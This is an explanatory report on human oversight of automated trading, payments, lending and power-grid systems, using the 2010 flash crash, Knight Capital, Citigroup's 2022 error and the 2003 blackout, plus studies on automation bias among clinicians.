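# Human oversight of automated markets and other critical economic systems, and how the law could require it

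## Automated decisions in markets and infrastructure, and what human oversight means

Human oversight of automated economic systems means that people supervise the computer programs that make decisions in financial markets and in services such as payments, lending and electricity supply. Many of these programs act faster than a person can read a number on a screen. The firms that run them remain responsible for the results, and a law on oversight would add a duty to have someone in place who can judge what a program is doing and correct it. Such supervision is hard to define when nobody can watch each decision, a problem that is easiest to see in share trading.

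### One order, from investor to exchange

An investor opens an app and asks to buy 200 shares of a company at the best price available. The app belongs to a broker, a firm that places orders on exchanges for its clients. A generation ago, one of the broker's employees would have taken the order by telephone. Now the broker's software checks that the account holds enough money and that the order is not absurdly large. These are pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. Another program, the order router, compares the places where the share trades and picks one.

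The exchange checks the order against its order book, the running list of unfilled offers to buy and sell the share, sorted by price and usually, at the same price, by time of arrival. Suppose the cheapest sellers are offering 150 shares at £10.02 and another 300 at £10.03. The exchange's matching program buys the investor the 150 shares at £10.02 and the remaining 50 at £10.03, then reports a purchase at an average of £10.0225, without anyone at the broker or the exchange having looked at the order.

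The seller was quite likely a program as well. Market makers are firms that keep offers to buy and sell in the book at the same time and profit from the gap between the two prices. A market maker that buys at £10.00 and sells at £10.02 earns two pence a share. It loses money when the price moves before it can change its offers, because faster traders will take the outdated ones. So its program revises its prices constantly, and may raise them within a fraction of a millisecond of selling those 150 shares.

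Large investors need programs for a different reason. If a pension fund sent an order to buy 500,000 shares all at once, it would push up the price it paid, so its broker uses an execution algorithm to split the order into small pieces and time each one. Both the broker and the market maker are doing algorithmic trading, in which a computer program determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. High-frequency trading is a type of algorithmic trading in which firms send and cancel very many orders at very high speed and hold positions briefly. Much electronic market making is high-frequency trading, but executing a pension fund's order over an afternoon is not.

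Most human judgement in an automated market comes before or after the trade. In the 200-share purchase, the investor chose the share and the number, and programs did the rest. People had earlier written the software and set the limits in the pre-trade control, and they may look at the records that evening.

### Four levels of human involvement

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets on 25 May 2026. According to IOSCO's press release, carried in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), the toolkit applies to everything from older machine-learning models to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, without a person approving each step. The toolkit sorts human involvement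 into four levels, and a legal bulletin on Mondaq gives the definitions. IOSCO wrote them for AI, but they fit any trading program. The examples below are illustrations.

| Level | What the system can do | An example from trading |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | It cannot act on its own output. A person uses the output or ignores it. | A model ranks shares by expected return. A fund manager reads the list and decides what to buy. |
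| Human in the loop | It acts only if a person approves. | A program prepares an order, with price and size, and sends it once a trader clicks "approve". |
| Human on the loop | It acts unless a person stops it. | An execution algorithm works through the pension fund's order while a trader watches and can halt it. |
| Human out of the loop | It acts without human involvement in the individual decision. | A market maker's program changes its prices many times a second. |

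JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 that the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The restriction applies to AI, not to conventional trading algorithms, which follow rules that programmers write in advance and have run for years without a person involved in each decision.

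The practical difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is what happens when the person does nothing. While a trader is at lunch, no orders go out if the trader is in the loop and must approve each one, but all of them go out if the trader is on the loop and can only stop them.

The level of human oversight also has to be judged separately for each decision a program makes or carries out. Humans are out of the loop for each price the market maker's program posts, but the head of the trading desk, who can switch the program off, is on the loop for the strategy as a whole. A law that required only "a human on the loop", without specifying which decisions, would therefore let a firm claim compliance by seating somebody in front of a screen showing the day's profits.

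More human involvement is also not always feasible. If a market maker's staff had to approve every price change, its prices would always be out of date. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission wants controls on AI in proportion to what an application may do and the damage it could cause, but does not require a person to approve every output or action, according to *代理型AI席捲金融業*, an article by the Hong Kong news site HK01 (香港01).

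### The five parts of qualified oversight

The four levels specify where a person stands in the process, but not whether that person can do anything useful there. IOSCO's toolkit, as quoted by Mondaq, says overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It also says firms should consider whether the overseer knows the system's design and limitations well enough.

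Qualified human oversight is supervision by an identified person who has the competence, information, authority and time to change what a system does. Regulators' guidance addresses each of these elements, but it is scattered across documents and much of it is not binding.

The identified person comes first because the other four describe that person. In non-binding guidance from 2021, IOSCO encouraged regulators to consider requiring firms to designate senior managers responsible for overseeing the development, testing, deployment and monitoring of AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its own examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. It will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). A law has to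 specify which of these roles it means, because they will often be held by different people. The trader who could stop a program while it is running is seldom the executive who approved its limits.

Competence means knowing the system well enough to recognise when it is going wrong. A trader who has only seen an execution algorithm on quiet days may not know how it behaves when trading volume triples. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the good practices the FCA described include trained oversight staff.

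How deeply an overseer must understand an AI system is disputed. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records several participants' view that the traditional way of checking models could not last. They argued that it is no longer tenable to insist on understanding how increasingly complex AI turns inputs into outputs, and that more effort should go into testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Regulated firms have an interest in a standard that is easier to meet. But if they are right about the technology, a competent overseer must know how the system normally behaves and which conditions the tests didn't cover, and may not be able to know much more.

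An overseer needs information about the system while it runs. For a trading program, this would include the orders it has sent and cancelled, the shares it holds, and how close it is to its limits. A profit figure alone is not enough, because a malfunctioning program can make money for a while.

Authority is the power to halt or change the system without first having to persuade those who profit from it. The FCA found gaps in this authority. Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who governed them, and when risks emerged there was no clear way to escalate the issue or challenge a decision, National Law Review notes.

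A supervisor can prevent a fault from causing serious harm only if they can notice it, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. Suppose a faulty program loses £100,000 a second and its supervisor, who is alert, well trained and free to act, needs 40 seconds to stop it. The firm still loses £4 million. More training might cut the 40 seconds to 20, but it will not cut them to a hundredth of a second. Where a person cannot act in time, the remaining options are to slow the system down or to cap in advance how much it can do before somebody checks it.

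A person who lacks any one of the five cannot do the job, however well the other four are in order.

### How much is automated

India has some of the clearest public figures on algorithmic trading, and its market is large enough for them to matter. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) accounted for 51.3% of the world's exchange-traded equity futures and options contracts in the financial year to March 2026, and ranked third among equity exchanges by number of trades, according to NSE's *Market Pulse July 2026* (2026). (Futures and options are derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.)

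Business Standard (2025), using the exchange's data, reported that algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of the value traded in the NSE's cash market, where investors trade shares rather than derivatives, by the end of February 2025. People had done most of the trading in that market until the 2023–24 financial year. Algorithms had dominated derivatives trading for most of a decade.

Human dealers now handle a smaller share of trading in the same market. *On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026) reports that dealer-operated systems' share of cash-market turnover fell from more than 60% in the year to March 2015 to about 25.1% in the year to March 2026. The rest includes orders that investors enter themselves online as well as algorithmic trades. In a survey by the Association of NSE Members of India, more than half of the stockbrokers had adopted algorithmic trading or were piloting it, while one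 in five had no plans to adopt it, according to Informist's *More stockbrokers moving to algo trade, says Association of NSE Members* (2026).

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed UK financial firms about AI four times, the longest such series. The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (November 2024), found that three quarters of its 118 firms used AI. About 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making, as The Stack reported in *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. About 46% of firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, the basis for the headline of Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

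The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024, so Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises care in comparing the two years. Most of the detail comes from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

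That 2% is a share of firms, while the 2% from 2024 is a share of AI uses, so the two figures can't show whether anything changed. A more useful figure for markets is that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to do things like execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

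The newer answers on how well firms understand their systems are less reassuring. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems they had bought. According to Legal 500, bought systems made up 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, and 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract for these. Firms were also better at checking a system before they switched it on than at monitoring it afterwards. Of the five parts of qualified oversight, competence and information look weakest for many of the systems that matter most. The answers are self-reported and cover only the firms that took part.

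Hong Kong's regulator surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026. According to 香港01, 30% were using AI agents and another 25% were piloting them, and the uses included some trading-related work.

Different definitions explain much of the gap between the Indian numbers, in which machines do most of the trading, and the British numbers, in which almost no firm lets a machine decide. A trading algorithm that follows fixed rules can place thousands of orders without a person and still fall outside a survey about AI. A law that applied only to AI could also miss it.

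### Electricity, payments and credit

The same question arises wherever a program's decision takes effect before a person can review it. On an electricity grid, supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls adjust the output of power stations, and protective relays cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, well before an operator could. The operator supervises the grid as a whole but takes no part in individual disconnections, even though one can overload neighbouring lines and cause them to disconnect too.

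Payments can be hard to reverse. The Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards for financial regulation, proposed in June 2026 that firms require human approval for high-risk actions by AI agents, such as transactions above a set size, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). Its final guidance in October kept the idea as risk-based triggers for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Under such a rule, a person would approve large payments but might never see small ones.

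Lending is slower, and a loan officer could in principle spend an hour on each application. But attention is limited, and a flawed model can turn down thousands of applicants before anyone notices a pattern. In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 76% expected banks to be making autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, while 42% said their bank had no defined way to shut off a model that crossed its preset limits, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). Two of the survey's three sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI to banks, which is a reason to discount the forecast somewhat, but less of a reason to doubt what the bankers said about their own banks.

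## Four failures, and what the people in charge could see and do

A survey can show whether a bank has a way to shut off a failing system, but investigations of real failures give better evidence of whether anyone would use it in time. Officials have reconstructed three trading failures and one power blackout in enough detail to compare what each system was doing with what its operators knew.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

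On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in less than five minutes, with no news to explain it, and regained most of the loss within about 15 minutes. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use E-minis to bet on the share market as a whole or to protect themselves against a fall. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

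On May 6, 2010, prices had been slipping all day on bad news from Europe. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US regulators for futures (the CFTC) and for shares (the SEC). It begins at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, identify the company as Waddell & Reed.

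The company set an execution algorithm to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute. It set no minimum price or duration. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next, and if trading tripled, so would its sales. This rule works well enough when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

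The same company had made a sale of this size before. That time, people entered some of the orders by hand over the course of a day, and several algorithms handled the rest, using price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used E-mini transactions from 3 to 6 May to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded, and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounts made up about a third of trading volume in the three days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group would hold anywhere near 75,000.

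Once the fast firms had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they sold, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, by the regulators' count, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Volume soared, although hardly anyone new was buying. The sell program set its pace by volume, so it sold faster. By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

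At that moment an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, halted trading for five seconds without anyone at the exchange having to decide on the pause. It was a kind of circuit breaker, an exchange rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast. CME's version takes effect when a chain of waiting orders would push the price beyond a set distance, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and soon began to rise.

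The share market had no equivalent control, and many shares kept falling. Firms that normally offered to buy shares had programs that stopped trading when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could work out what was happening. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, and it put people back in charge. But so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled them.

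The fund company could have ended its sale at any time by cancelling the rest of the order. It had 13 minutes before the pause, plenty of time for an attentive person to do so. Anyone watching the E-mini could see the price and the buy orders at the ten nearest price levels. But traders' identities were hidden, so it was hard to tell that much of the volume came from a few fast firms passing contracts back and forth. The program kept going until about 2:51 and sold the other 40,000 contracts while prices recovered.

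Hundreds of billions of dollars in market value disappeared and came back within half an hour. The lasting losses fell on investors who sold near the bottom and whose trades were not canceled. Menkveld and Yueshen found in *The Flash Crash* (2019) that such a crash can also be extremely costly for the large seller. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, described the sale as genuine hedging and maintained that its own markets had functioned properly all day.

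Researchers still disagree about the causes. Yueshen, writing for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, said the cause was still not understood. The regulators' staff blamed the large sale in an already unsettled market. Kirilenko and colleagues report that high-frequency traders responded to price changes much as they had on the three previous days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. That counts against the idea that high-frequency traders set off the crash by suddenly acting differently, although they did sell about 2,000 contracts into a falling market shortly before the pause. The regulators' staff relied partly on an early version of this study, so it isn't an independent check on their report.

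Menkveld and Yueshen emphasize the links between markets more. Normally, when futures become cheap relative to shares, some traders buy the futures and sell the shares, which spreads the selling over both markets. The two researchers present what they call suggestive evidence that this trade broke down, so the seller had to rely on buyers in a single market.

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash. Sarao had used a program that placed very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close. This practice, known as spoofing, gave a false impression of heavy selling. On 6 May the program's orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini book. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a separate civil case, a court ordered him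 to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up $12.9 million in gains, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book that day, but not to causing the crash. The timing also casts doubt on the government's theory. The CFTC puts the cancellation of the program's orders at 1:40 p.m. in Chicago (2:40 in New York), a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall began. Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the guilty plea, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. They examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found that imbalances so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. The large sale and the unsettled market were enough to explain the fall.

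They were less sure what had ended the crash. During it, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the public data feed later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices began to rise almost immediately. The label, more than the pause in futures trading, may therefore have persuaded traders to come back, though Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary. In testimony in May 2010, CME Group pointed out that futures stopped falling at the moment of the pause, while shares kept falling. CME was defending its own control, but the timing does support its case. Whichever explanation is right, anyone who relied on those trade reports was looking at prices up to a minute and a half old, in a crash that lasted less than five minutes.

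### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

There is much less dispute about what went wrong at Knight Capital, because it happened inside one firm. Knight was an American broker and market maker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The facts come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted in a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

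Knight's order router, SMARS, split clients' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once they had filled the client's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different part of the router and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. The move had broken Power Peg, so if anything switched it on again, it would keep sending orders however many shares Knight had already traded.

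In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The switch now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

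The first signs came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending a group of staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. For almost an hour and a half, someone who opened one and knew what Power Peg was could have taken the router out of service before it did any damage.

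After 9:30, the eighth server received orders carrying the reused switch and began to trade without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 client orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the clients' orders were complete, but it could not send this information to the router.

Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a client's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the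 large positions were coming from.

Knight's people were therefore on the loop. They knew that something was badly wrong, but they didn't know what, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a repair, they tried the natural step of undoing the latest change, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg then responded to the switch on those servers too.

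By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. The orders also affected other investors, as the prices of 37 of the shares moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

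The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, less than 3% of the trading loss, in the first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. Knight had carried out the reviews that the rule required. In 2011 its compliance department concluded that the controls were adequate, mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because staff had mistakenly left test data in a different system, and it corrected only that system. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the required annual certificate without noticing that it stated that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply.

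The SEC concluded that Knight could have averted the incident by having a second technician check the installation, or by having a procedure for dealing with the emails. That is probably right, though a second technician might also have missed a server. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no automatic check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that could block further orders. These two controls could have reduced the loss even if nobody at Knight had understood the fault.

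### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup did have automatic limits, and they stopped more than half of a far larger mistake. Some were hard blocks, which the person placing an order cannot override. But Citigroup also relied on soft blocks, which are warnings that the person can dismiss.

The mistake happened in London on the morning of a UK public holiday. A trader on Citigroup's Delta 1 desk, which deals in products that closely follow the price of shares or indices, meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs*, the trader typed 58 million into the order system's field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

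A window then opened with 711 lines of warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader could dismiss the window without reading the rest. The trader did approve the order, but could do so without seeing most of the reasons to refuse it.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, but it had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, so the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm. According to the FCA, the algorithm was designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day, so the damage built up gradually. By the time the trader cancelled the order, after about 15 minutes, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges. That was less than 1% of what it had received but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Some European share indices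 dropped sharply for a few minutes during the sale.

Citigroup also had staff whose job was to monitor trading in real time, but the FCA found that they were too slow to pass on the internal alerts about the order. The person who had made the mistake stopped the order.

Citigroup lost roughly $50 million on the trades and was fined more than that. The FCA imposed £27,766,200, reduced by 30% from about £39.7 million because Citigroup settled. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, imposed another £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024). The case was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the authority. The fines covered weaknesses in Citigroup's trading controls from April 2018 to May 2022, as the information service Better Regulation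 notes, rather than one typing error.

### The North American blackout of 14 August 2003

In the three trading failures, people had minutes to act. The power grid operators in northern Ohio had about an hour on 14 August 2003, but did not use it because they did not know anything was wrong.

The blackout began shortly after 4 p.m. and hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Parts of the United States had no electricity for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio.

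Operators in a grid control room cannot watch every line all the time, so they rely on software that sounds an alarm when a line disconnects or a reading goes out of range. At FirstEnergy this software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. Nothing on the operators' screens showed the failure, so the lack of alarms looked the same as normal operation. The server that ran the alarms failed at 2:41, and its backup failed at 2:54. The remaining displays slowed until a screen could take almost a minute to refresh.

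FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the servers had failed because the system had paged them automatically. They restarted the equipment at 3:08 and believed they had fixed it. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not check this with the control room.

Meanwhile, the grid was getting weaker. Power lines heat up and sag as they carry more current, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath some of its lines. One high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected at 3:05, a second at 3:32 and a third at 3:41, although none was carrying more than its rated load. After each disconnection, the current moved to the remaining lines.

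Outsiders saw some of this before FirstEnergy did. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, phoned to ask about a shared line that had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had received no alarm and could not confirm the disconnection. More calls followed, but the control room did not realise until about 3:42 that its alarm system had failed. A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, was supposed to provide a second check, but its program for analysing the state of the grid was out of action for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had fixed a fault and then forgotten to switch the automatic runs back on.

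Smaller lines then began to fail one after another. Just before 4:06 a fourth major line disconnected, and after that the failure spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Protective relays cut off lines and power stations across the region to save them from damage, and more than 500 generating units shut down. The cascade ended within about seven minutes, when the grid had split into separate areas, some without power and others with enough generation of their own to keep running.

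The Task Force concluded that deliberately disconnecting customers using about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth major line failed could have kept the blackout from spreading. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. But it would have cut off electricity to a large part of two cities, and operators who believed the grid was normal had no reason to consider such a drastic step.

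Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The Task Force found that FirstEnergy had violated reliability standards, but these were voluntary at the time, so the company was not fined.

### The four cases side by side

The information that Knight's staff needed was in emails that nobody read. At FirstEnergy, a neighbouring utility had the missing information, as did computer staff who did not call the control room. More data would not have helped much unless it reached a person who could act on it. Lack of authority mattered less. No operator in the four cases tried to stop the system and was overruled, although Knight's staff had no guidance on when to use their authority.

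The four cases come from investigations of failures, so they cannot show how often supervisors catch errors early. The table simplifies each case, because people were closer to some decisions than to others. Its third column is a judgement based on the official findings.

| Event | Level of human involvement | Missing part of oversight | What stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | On the loop for the large sale; out of the loop for trades among fast firms | Information about who was really buying; time, in the last seconds | An automatic five-second pause in futures trading, though researchers dispute its role in the recovery |
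| Knight Capital, 2012 | On the loop for the router; out of the loop for each order | Information about the cause; competence, since staff had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes |
| Citigroup, 2022 | In the loop for the basket; on the loop once the algorithm was selling | Information in a form the trader could use | Automatic controls blocked $255 billion; the trader cancelled the rest |
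| Blackout, 2003 | On the loop for the grid; out of the loop for protective relays | Information, because the alarms had failed silently | No person stopped it; the cascade ended when the grid had split into separate areas |

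## Why people struggle to supervise fast systems

The mistakes in the four failures resemble ones that people supervising automated systems have made for decades, in cockpits and hospitals as well as on trading floors, so individual carelessness probably doesn't fully explain them.

### What a delay costs

When a faulty program loses money at a steady rate, the loss before somebody stops it is roughly:

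loss = loss per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to act)

Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second. At that rate, a stop after 10 seconds would have limited the loss to $1.7 million, and a stop after five minutes would have limited it to $51 million.

The slowest step differs from case to case. Knight's senior staff noticed the unwanted positions almost as soon as the market opened, and nearly all the delay came from working out what to do. FirstEnergy's operators took almost an hour and a half to notice that their alarms had failed. A better alarm would have helped FirstEnergy a great deal. It would have helped Knight much less, because Knight needed a rule for when to disconnect the router.

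Some limits are too tight for any person to enforce. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, an average of $2.5 million for every second of faulty trading. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit. At that average pace, they would have passed it in under a second, before anyone could have read the figure.

Knight's losses did not grow at a constant rate, because its own orders moved prices. The SEC found that in 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. A firm that keeps buying pushes up the price it pays, and the price may drop back when the buying ends. If prices move in proportion to the size of the position, the loss grows with the square of the time. Stopping after five of the 45 minutes would then have cost one eighty-first of the total, or about $5.7 million, instead of the $51 million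 implied by a constant rate. The last five minutes would have cost about $97 million. The true curve probably lies between these two estimates, because each trade also has a cost that does not depend on the size of the position.

Two other factors make the figures for 10 seconds and five minutes only rough guides to scale. The failed repair made the problem worse partway through, so losses did not build at a steady rate. And Knight still held billions of dollars of shares after the orders stopped, so its final loss depended on the prices at which it could sell them.

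### Attention

Supervisors can respond quickly only to what they are watching. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for rare faults, which people do badly. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces, and explained both poor monitoring and automation bias by how people divide limited attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Skipping them is understandable, since most checks on a reliable machine find nothing. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality,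 warns that if AI rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few it does make.

Many of the recent experiments use doctors. In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across the 8,000 pairs of readings, correct advice turned 833 wrong diagnoses into right ones, while wrong advice turned 132 right diagnoses into wrong ones. That is a net benefit for patients, but those 132 made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians still made with the AI. The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's errors beforehand and warned them not to rely on it completely. Of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards, none accepted that the AI had misled them.

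More training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% on average. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from the second group missing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

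Experience partly protects people from following a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

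Time pressure may make people's mistakes larger when they follow a machine, even if it doesn't make those mistakes more frequent. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert whose first estimate had been on the right side of a clinical threshold switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Half of these cases occurred with the countdown and half without, but the average error was about 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. Nineteen cases in each group are too few to be sure, and some experts might have changed their estimates on a second look even without the AI.

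Agreement with a wrong machine also doesn't prove that the machine caused the error. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists made 93 AI-aided diagnoses that matched a wrong answer from the AI. In 81 of those cases, the pathologist had also been wrong when working alone, so the AI could have misled the pathologist in only the other 12.

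How a system presents its errors also affects whether people catch and correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort. Citigroup's trader had a similarly easy way to avoid the effort, because most of the warnings could be dismissed unread. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily identified a fault when it made a visible check fail, but when the checks passed despite the fault, they often missed it and remained highly confident. FirstEnergy's alarm system also failed silently.

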